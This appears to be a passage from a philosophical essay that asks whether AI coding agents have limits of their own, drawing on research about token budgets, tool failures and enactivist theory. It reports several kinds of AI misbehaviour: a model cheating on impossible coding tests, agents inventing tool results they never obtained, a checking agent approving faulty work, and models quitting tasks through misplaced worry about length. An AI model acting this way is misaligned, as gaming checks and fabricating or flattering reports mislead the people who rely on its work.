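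Anthropic saw the same hurrying in Sonnet 4.5. Compaction did not stop it, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history, so Anthropic's engineers built context resets into their harness. The behaviour had largely gone in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, and they removed the resets. The tendency to hurry therefore depends on the model and is not an unavoidable result of a finite context window.

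The blogger's test separated the stated limit from the real one in another way. When the blogger told Sonnet 4.5 in the prompt that about 500 tokens remained, although it had plenty of room, it wrote shorter plans but still got every task right. When the blogger instead capped answers at 250 tokens without warning, 82 per cent broke off before the end. The model did not shorten its answers to fit, because nothing in its context mentioned the cap.

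The most careful measurements come from *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for 3 disks and 4,095 for 12. Judge models then searched the six models' reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long to write out.

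Across 1,585 attempts, answers with such a statement were about 15 percentage points less likely to be correct, after adjustment for the model and the number of disks. Even when correct, they were about 54 per cent longer. This worry accounted for 73 per cent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, but only 11 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's and 5 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The remaining failures were attempts that went wrong.

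Igbinedion and colleagues think the models give up because they overestimate how long an answer will be. They asked each model to estimate the length of a solution it had already written. The estimates were about 24 per cent too high when the model had expressed worry about length and 19 per cent too low when it had not. Because the models made these estimates after writing the solutions, the estimates do not show that overestimating length caused any model to give up.

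Some of the worry was also justified. By the researchers' figures, a Claude model needs about 25 tokens per move, so the 4,095 moves of the 12-disk solution would take about 102,000 tokens. The researchers allowed these models at most 64,000, so a Claude model that declined to write out every move was right about its limit. The judge models also made mistakes. In a sample of 50 attempts, they flagged worry in 21 per cent of those that human readers considered free of it and missed it in 20 per cent of the rest.

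The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on reasoning that had led to correct answers without any expression of the worry. They used stacks with even numbers of disks and tested the model on odd numbers:

| Disks | Worry before training | Worry after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 28% | 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
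| 7 | 63% | 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

The choice of training examples mattered. A copy trained on all the correct answers, including those that expressed the worry, got only 46.7 per cent right with 5 disks. But with 7 disks, expressions of the worry nearly halved while accuracy barely changed, so most of the failures there must have had another cause.

This training makes a model less likely to give up, but not necessarily better at tracking a limit. The examples included only successes, so the model never saw a case in which stopping was right. An experimenter could test whether it had learned to judge its limits by mixing puzzles whose answers fit in the available space with puzzles whose answers don't, and counting how often it stopped on each kind. The study also concerns the space a model needs for one answer. An agent whose context window fills over hours of work faces a related but different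 problem.

### What happens inside the model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic identified patterns of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it, and recorded the typical activity. In one long coding session, the "desperate" pattern became active and the "happy" pattern weakened when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient.

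The "desperate" pattern can affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues artificially strengthened or weakened it while the model worked on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they suppressed the pattern and about 70 per cent when they strengthened it. In some cases the cheating increased while the model's written reasoning remained calm in tone.

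Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the pattern makes the model cut corners, but only on tasks unrelated to token budgets. Their evidence that a shrinking budget activates the pattern is a single transcript. They could test both claims together by suppressing the pattern in runs that are low on tokens and checking whether the model stops hurrying.

Even then, the pattern would not be much like hunger. The researchers found that these patterns follow whatever emotion is relevant to the current passage, including the emotions of fictional characters, and found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The "desperate" pattern seems to depend on what the text is about, unlike a bacterium's metabolism, which runs down whether or not any text mentions it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research for general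 readers, stresses that the findings don't show whether language models feel anything.

### Budgets for tools and money

Agents can also have budgets separate from the context window. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set separate limits on how many times an agent could search the web and open a page. They found that giving ordinary agents more calls soon stopped helping. The agents settled on an answer, or concluded that they were stuck, with much of their budget unused.

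The researchers then added a note after every tool result that gave the calls used and the calls left. They tried this with three models on three sets of questions, allowing 100 calls of each tool. Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points. With a smaller budget, the note had a clear effect on how Gemini 2.5 Pro worked:

| Budget for each tool | Note | Average searches | Average pages opened | Cost per question | Accuracy |
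|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents | 10.3% |
| 10 | Yes | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents | 12.8% |
| 100 | No | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents | 12.6% |

With ten calls of each tool, the agent that received the note matched an agent with ten times the budget, at about two-thirds of the cost. But it made more calls and spent more than an agent on the same small budget without the note, so the note moved it closer to its limit. This makes sense for a search agent, because unused calls have no value. Leftover food makes an animal safer, so the same change in behaviour might harm it.

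Good use of a budget is therefore poor evidence that an agent monitors how close it is to running out. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested monitoring more directly. At each step of a task, the agent had to give a lower and an upper estimate of the budget it still needed, and raise an alert if it was unlikely to finish. For example, an agent with 40,000 tokens left that expected to need between 50,000 and 70,000 should raise the alert. The study tested five leading agents in four environments and found that agents that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at this monitoring, with a correlation of only about 0.35 between the two abilities. Training could improve an agent's awareness of its budget.

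Some developers tell the model more than how much of its budget remains. A prompt from *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives the model, after each step, the number of tokens left and the number the last step used. The model must then state how many the next step will take. Like the most successful of Egbert's model cells, it has information about both a level and its rate of change. However, the budget covers only what the model writes, so tool results could fill the context window while plenty of the budget remained.

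It also matters whether anything enforces the budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a feature for newer models such as Claude Fable 5, shows the model a running countdown so that it can pace itself, but the countdown is only advisory. A spending cap is stricter. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) explains how a developer can set a maximum cost for a session on Anthropic's service. The service adds up the cost and pauses the session when the total reaches the cap, which the developer can then raise or remove.

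### Errors and loops

A failed tool call does not usually stop an agent, because the harness can turn the failure into text. In Anthropic's system, if the container that runs an agent's code fails, the harness passes the model an error message, and the model can ask for a new container. Other harnesses act before the model does. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes an add-on for Google's agent software that retries a failed tool up to three times, with guidance on what went wrong. OpenAI's software turns the failure into a message whose wording a developer can choose. When an agent recovers well, the reason may therefore be either the model or the harness.

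Models often handle such messages badly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a study that used real faults, such as a locked database or a truncated query result, so that the researchers could check the agents' answers against the truth. Agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68 per cent of cases. In 6 to 26 per cent of the runs with a fault, they confidently gave a result they had never obtained. In other runs, they kept repeating a call that could not succeed or drifted from the original task. When a second language model checked each claim against the tools' output, agents recovered correctly more often and fabricated less.

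Anthropic's engineers also found it useful to have one agent do the work and another check it, because agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it even when it was mediocre. In one comparison, a single agent built a program for making video games, but the games it produced did not respond to the player. A group of agents that included a separate tester produced games that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The tester needed a lot of adjustment. In early runs it monitored the work without regulating it, finding real faults but then arguing that they were unimportant and approving the work.

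Agents can sometimes correct their errors without outside help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) records when errors occur, whether the agent recognizes them and whether it recovers, and trains a system to predict which errors an agent will correct on its own. It distinguishes between recovering from an error and completing the whole task. This distinction is useful because an agent can correct every error it notices and still fail, or ignore an error that turns out not to matter.

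### The checks on one coding agent

The agent that is fixing the double-charging program runs on Sonnet 4.5 and receives a count of its tokens after every tool call. Whether it is adaptive depends first on what we take the system to be:

| Candidate | When the window is full | When spending reaches the cap | When a tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text now in the window | Gives way to a summary or is lost | Stays as it is | Grows by an error message |
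| This run | Stops unless the harness makes room | Pauses | Usually continues |
| The model | No change | No change | No change |
| The whole service | No change | No change | Usually no change |

The run is the only promising candidate for what an AI agent might keep viable by tracking its context. A full context window doesn't endanger the model or the service, and the text in the window changes at every step. We can define the run as the record of what has happened on a task, together with whatever keeps extending it. The harness, the software that extends the record, is replaceable. Anthropic's managed system stores the record outside the harness, so if the harness crashes, a new one can read the record and continue from the last event. Anthropic's earlier design kept everything in one container, and when the container failed, the run was lost.

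The second check is what ends the run. If the harness compacts the text automatically, a full window is an inner limit, like the temperature at which a dog starts to pant. If the harness cannot make room, the run stops, but somebody could still restart it from the record, so it is more like a dormant spore. A full window is a viability boundary only if the harness cannot make room and nobody can resume the run. Resets are harder to classify because, as with the glider, the answer depends on what counts as the same system. Someone who identifies the run with one continuous conversation would count the agent that reads the handoff note as a successor.

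For the third check, suppose two runs have each used 150,000 of their 200,000 tokens. One is reading test logs that add 10,000 tokens per step, so it will fill its window in five steps. The other adds 500 tokens per step, so it will take a hundred. If both start to wrap up at the same token count, the agent is responding to the level and not to the tendency. *ContextBudget* suggests a cleaner comparison, in which two runs have the same amount of text but one is about to receive a much longer tool result.

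An experimenter should also give the agent a false count of its remaining tokens, to separate this proxy from the number actually left. Task budgets make this easy on the newer models because the developer can set the number from which the countdown starts, as Anthropic explains. In two runs with identical histories, the agent could be told that 20,000 tokens remain in one and 200,000 in the other. Cognition's observations suggest that Sonnet 4.5 would probably follow the reported figure, and that it might misjudge even an accurate one. Its monitoring of the limit would then be no more accurate than the software's count.

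Most of the reported behaviour falls short on the fourth check. Suppose an agent has 20,000 tokens left in its context window and its remaining work would take 30,000. If it skips an optional test that takes 12,000, it can finish with 2,000 to spare. This may be best for its user, but the window is fuller than before and the run is over. The agent avoided the limit by finishing its task first. A bacterium has no equivalent, because it has no task whose completion would make its death a success.

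If the agent instead deleted 90,000 tokens of old test output, it would have 110,000 tokens free and could do the remaining work, run the optional test and take on something else. An experimenter could check whether the deletion saved the run by disabling it in another copy of the agent and giving that copy the same work. An agent like the one in *ContextBudget* could pass this check if it deleted text before a long result but not before a short one. A run with automatic compaction might also pass, but the harness would be responsible. A harness that compacts at a fixed token count responds only to the current level, as the relay in Ashby's homeostat did.

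Errors need a separate test because a failed tool is more likely to spoil the result than to end the run. An agent can make up an answer after a tool fails and still finish its run normally. Errors endanger the run when the agent repeats them, because each attempt uses up context. If each failed attempt adds 3,000 tokens, an agent with 60,000 left can make 20 attempts before its window is full. The relevant tendency is whether the attempts are making progress. Suppose two runs each have three failing tests, but the number has fallen from twelve to seven to three in one and stayed at three in the other. An agent that monitors its progress should carry on in the first case and try something else in the second.

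Spending can threaten a run in the same way, since a loop that retries an unreliable test all night also runs up a bill. An agent that saw its costs and switched to a cheaper approach might delay reaching a spending cap, but it could not reduce what it had already spent. On Anthropic's service, reaching the cap only pauses the run, and the developer decides whether to raise the cap and let it continue.

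## Whether a limit the agent tracks is its own

A coding run that deletes old text before a long tool result arrives might pass the first four checks, at least if nothing else would make room for the result and nobody could resume the run. The last check is about where the limit comes from, because a system's success at tracking a limit does not establish that it has anything of its own to lose. Most enactivists who have written about language models think these systems have nothing of their own to lose.

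### Serving a purpose and having one

Hans Jonas, whose account of metabolism Weber and Varela used, raised this problem in a critique of cybernetics. Early cyberneticists had described a homing torpedo as purposeful because it corrects its course by feedback. Jonas argued that such a device serves its users' purpose and has none of its own. Feedback explains how the torpedo reaches the ship, but the navy wanted the ship sunk. The torpedo blows up if it succeeds, and nothing in how it works makes this outcome good or bad for it.

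Di Paolo similarly says of robots that acting scared is not the same as being scared. A short script could count tokens and print "I am running out of room and need to hurry" when the count reaches 180,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes similar sentences for much more complicated reasons, but we cannot tell from the sentence alone whether either system is in danger of anything. Di Paolo advises looking at how the system is organized, especially whether its own activity keeps it in existence.

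Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that no algorithm meets this standard. He accepts that a program can choose among tasks without human help, but he concludes that its goals always come from somebody else, citing an encyclopedia's definition of a software agent as acting "on behalf of an individual or an organization". A cell's primary goal, by contrast, is to keep making itself, and nobody gave it that goal.

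His argument rests on how a cell combines its instructions with its machinery. Genes code for enzymes, and the cell needs enzymes to copy and read its genes. The enzymes must also fold into the right shape, which depends on chemical conditions the whole cell maintains. Engineers, by contrast, keep a computer's software and hardware as separate as possible so that one machine can run many programs. A coding agent might rewrite its own harness, but it does not make the processor it runs on, and that processor could run a spreadsheet equally well.

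Jaeger grants that software can imitate self-production. Some patterns in cellular automata copy themselves, and some formal systems have operations that can rewrite the program's own rules. He doubts that such a simulation could ever capture everything a living thing can do, and he notes that current AI models are not built on these principles. His separate conclusion, that artificial general intelligence was extremely unlikely without a new approach, has held up less well. Language models have become far more capable since 2023 without self-production, so a system can apparently gain a great deal of ability without it.

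A defender of AI agents could object that bacteria did not choose their goals either, since natural selection shaped their receptors and flagella much as training shaped the model. Enactivists can reply that this history is not what makes a limit the bacterium's own. If a chemist assembled an identical bacterium from scratch, it would still starve without food. By the same reasoning, the fact that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 does not show that a run's limits belong to someone else, so whether they are the run's own has to be decided by how the run works now.

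### What falls apart without maintenance

In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) analyse precariousness using the glider from the Game of Life. They distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, which roughly concern the system as a whole, the processes that make it up, and the energy and matter those processes need. For each type, they ask which aspects of the system are hardwired into its definition and which emerge and would disintegrate without ongoing maintenance. In the Game of Life, the grid and its rules are hardwired, so nothing that happens to a glider can damage them, but the glider emerges from them and can break up.

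In a coding run, the hardwired parts include the model, the window size and usually the harness. None of them wears out if the run goes badly. The record of the run emerges as the agent works, and includes the code it has read, the tests it has tried and its plan for the next step. A single deletion can destroy the whole record, but the record does not normally decay when the agent stops working. People supply the electricity and repairs that the storage needs.

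*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. It applies the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009. An agent must make or at least sustain itself as an individual, act by norms that follow from doing so, and be the source of its interactions. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the first two conditions and part of the third.

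A language model is not an individual in this sense because its activity neither produces nor changes it. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into more text, stay fixed after training. The only trace of its work is the text it has written, which the software feeds back in until the model produces an end marker or reaches the maximum length. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They also find it hard to say whether the system would be the text, the operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

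One reason given for denying that a model has norms of its own is that its training goal came from outside. This reason is weak, because natural selection is also external to a living bacterium. A better reason is that the model is in no danger of degrading if it does nothing. A third is that models do not realize they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them, but some agents now correct errors without outside help. Still, an agent that notices a failing test is judging its work by the standard of the task, and it could become very good at this without acquiring a norm that comes from its own existence.

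The remaining condition is easier for AI agents to meet. A bare model only responds to prompts. If the model can keep notes, make plans and call tools, its earlier output helps determine what it does next. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that more of the interaction then originates with the system, but they still do not consider it an agent, because it does not meet the other two conditions.

Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, take the same position on newer systems, including agents that manage a calendar or search for a product. They say these systems produce text that reads as if someone intended it because they learned from text that people wrote with intentions. They also compare a chatbot with a friend, who might get tired of hearing about the same problem repeatedly, or start to worry, while a chatbot can keep the same tone throughout.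 The friend's patience is limited because the friend has a life with other demands. A conversation with a chatbot might end because the context window is full, not because the chatbot has lost patience.

Cuffari and colleagues conclude that only the human has a stake in such an exchange, and they say that these exchanges do not take place unless a human starts them. The second claim is less true of agents like Conway Research's automata, which have a background program that runs while they are asleep. But being able to start without a human does not give a system a stake in anything. If the run that was fixing the double-charging program stopped halfway, customers would keep paying twice and the developer would have to start again. To show that the run had lost something too, we would have to show that it had been maintaining itself.

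### Sugar, temperature and context

A bacterium that lives on sugar is partly made of it, since it breaks the sugar down and uses the products for energy and building material. A thermostat is not made of the temperature it regulates, so a cold room is a problem only for the people in it. The coding run seems closer to the bacterium, because it consists largely of the text in its context. If someone deleted all of this text and every saved copy, the run would no longer exist.

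But a system can be made of something without depending on it as a bacterium depends on sugar. The comparison has to cover what the system does with the material and what happens when the system is idle:

| Question | Bacterium and sugar | Thermostat and temperature | Coding run and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system partly made of what it tracks? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does this material help to build the parts that respond to it? | Yes, including receptors and flagella | No | No, the model stays the same |
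| What happens if the system does nothing? | Its reserves run down | The room may get cold | Its context stays the same |
| What sets the limit? | The needs of its metabolism | Whoever sets the dial | The design of the model and harness |

Living things can have too much of what they need. This weakens an obvious objection to comparing context with sugar, which is that sugar keeps the bacterium going whereas text fills up the run's window. Egbert's model cell, for example, bursts if it is overfed. *Pregnant Agencies* argues that organisms are precarious primarily because they have to both produce themselves and keep themselves distinct from their surroundings, and too much of either would destroy the other. A cell would dissolve into the liquid around it if it let everything in, and starve if it let nothing in. Similarly, a coding run fills its window if it reads every file, but cannot fix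 the program if it reads none.

A more serious difference is what happens when the two are idle. Suppose the bacterium and the run both do nothing overnight. The bacterium continues to use energy to maintain itself, so it has less in the morning and may be dead. A run that had used 150,000 tokens by the evening has still used 150,000 in the morning, and it could stay under its limit indefinitely by taking no steps. A dormant spore can also wait a long time, but a cell has to make the spore first.

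A precarious system has to keep working to survive, but the run uses up its remaining space as it works, so stopping would be its safest policy. Its user would be right to call this a failure, but would be applying their own standard.

The text also plays a different role from sugar. A bacterium uses sugar to build and repair the parts with which it finds more sugar. The text in a run's context affects what the model writes next, but it does not build or repair the model, whose weights stay the same throughout the run. An agent that rewrote its own harness would be a partial exception, because the run would have produced some of the software that keeps it going.

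Designers set the window size, but the limit follows partly from how the model works. Barandiaran and Almendros explain that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, relates every token to every other token. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, could take in 2,048 tokens, which form about 4.2 million ordered pairs. Doubling the number of tokens would quadruple the pairs, to about 16.8 million. Handling so many pairs takes a lot of computation, which is one reason designers limit the window.

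For enactivists, a limit is a system's own if it follows from the processes by which the system keeps itself in existence. A bridge's maximum load follows from how it is built, but this does not give the bridge a norm. Running the model does nothing to maintain its architecture, so the size of its context window does not meet this standard, even though it is a real technical limit.

### Norms without metabolism

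A bacterium may be the wrong standard, since people have many norms that do not come from metabolism. Di Paolo allows that other self-sustaining patterns, such as habits, can also give rise to norms. The definition of an autonomous system in *The Enactive Approach to Habits* requires several processes that actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious circumstances, and does not mention chemistry.

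Barandiaran and Almendros accept norms of this sort too. They give the example of a philosopher who struggles to write a paper correctly because being a philosopher is part of who he is. His interests lead him to write, and writing helps sustain them. If he gave up philosophy for long enough, this part of his identity might disappear while his body stayed healthy.

A coding run could contain something a little like this. Suppose the agent keeps a to-do list in its context, and at each step it reads the list, does one of the jobs and writes an updated list. When the harness compacts the context, the list survives only if the summary includes it, and a summary is probably more likely to include a list that the agent has been using. The list would then persist because the agent uses it, and could be lost if the agent neglected it.

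An experimenter could test this with two copies of the agent, telling one to stop consulting the list and deleting the list from the other. If the first copy's list disappeared after a few compactions and the second copy stopped working through jobs in that way, the list and the way of working would depend on each other. But the limit of this pattern would be disuse, and the number of tokens left would matter only indirectly. A norm for keeping the list going would not make the context window the run's own limit, and the run might even do better without the list.

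Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from simple protocells to human beings and grounds it in systems that maintain themselves far from equilibrium. He starts with the puzzle of how a whispered word carrying about a billionth of a joule can set millions of people moving to another country, when pushing them there would take at least a billion joules. In computers too, a short line giving the number of tokens left can change what an AI system does for the next hour. A large response to a small signal therefore does not distinguish an agent from a machine, and on Barandiaran's account self-maintenance has to distinguish them.

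Artificial systems might still have limits of their own. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* describes an approach in which researchers specify only simple elements and the rules by which they interact. An agent's body has to form from these elements and hold together when something disturbs it. The researchers do not separately decide where the body ends or which disturbances will destroy it. Engineers who build coding agents, by contrast, specify the agent's parts and many of its limits in advance.

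An observer has to decide what counts as the same run of an AI agent, just as they have to decide what counts as the same glider. Once we have decided this for the glider, the rules of the grid determine which surroundings will destroy it. To find the run's limits, we still have to look up the size of the model's context window and what the harness does when the window is full.

Chen and Chen count a system as precarious even if a designer programmed the conditions for its survival, provided that the same individual bears the loss. They count language-model agents in a version of the game *Among Us* as only partly precarious because, although the agents can be killed, training rewards them for winning as a team and completing tasks. In a series of escape-room games, a wrong password can kill a character, but the same set of roles returns in the next game, so the death does not end the history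 that continues across games.

By this standard, a coding run that nobody could resume might be precarious. It could lose its capacity to continue, it could prevent this by deleting text, and the space it freed would affect what it could do later. A run that the harness could always restore would be more like the character in the escape room. The standard is useful for telling which artificial agents face lasting consequences from their actions. But it is meant to include limits set by a designer, so meeting it does not show whether a limit follows from the agent's own organization.

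Chanet and Eubelen (2019), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents?*, reject self-maintenance as the test of autonomy. They criticize what they call the identity-based model of autonomy and use four real-life cases to argue that autonomy can violate both self-maintenance and organizational closure. A hunger striker, for example, may be acting on her own convictions while her body heads towards its viability boundary. Jaeger, who treats staying alive as an organism's main goal, also admits exceptions, such as organisms that sacrifice themselves for their relatives.

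Chanet and Eubelen propose basing autonomy on activity, with norms that arise from processes spread across several settings. A coding agent's norms might then come from the practice of repairing software, which involves developers, tests and customers. The agent would not need to preserve itself to take part. This is probably the most promising way to credit AI agents with norms, but it makes the context window less important. The main norm in our example would be that customers pay once. A defender would also have to explain why the agent is more than a tool in this practice, since the software that runs the tests also contributes to it.

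### The run, the model and the firm

Whether the limit is the agent's own also depends on which system we mean. A full context window does not threaten the model, which would cease to exist only if people deleted every copy of its weights. A stored copy survives without running, so the model does not have to keep working to continue existing.

Models help to produce other models. Barandiaran and Almendros describe distillation, in which a large model writes examples from which a smaller one learns. DeepSeek used about 800,000 artificially generated chains of reasoning in this way. This resembles reproduction more than self-production, because the large model's output goes into a different model and leaves its own weights unchanged. People also decide which examples to use and pay for the training. The case for saying that a model's limits were its own would be stronger if its output helped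 to keep it running and it would be lost without that help.

The firm that operates the agent is a better candidate for a self-maintaining system. It sells the agent's work and uses the income to pay for the staff, computers and electricity that keep the agent working. If the firm stopped this activity, its bills would continue and its money would run out. A firm with $12 million that earns $8 million a month and spends $10 million has six months left. Its managers can notice the decline and try to reverse it by cutting costs or finding more customers.

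Whether a firm sets its own norms is debatable, since its owners can sell it, change its business or close it while it is still profitable. If it does, an agent that keeps its costs down might serve the firm much as a worker bee's foraging serves the hive in Mojica's account. But the limit would then belong to the firm, and much of the monitoring and regulation would come from people who already have their own needs and purposes. Attributing the firm's limit to the run would mean switching systems partway through the analysis, the mistake that the first check is meant to prevent. Keeping the run going can also conflict with what the firm needs, since the firm may need to stop a run that is wasting money.
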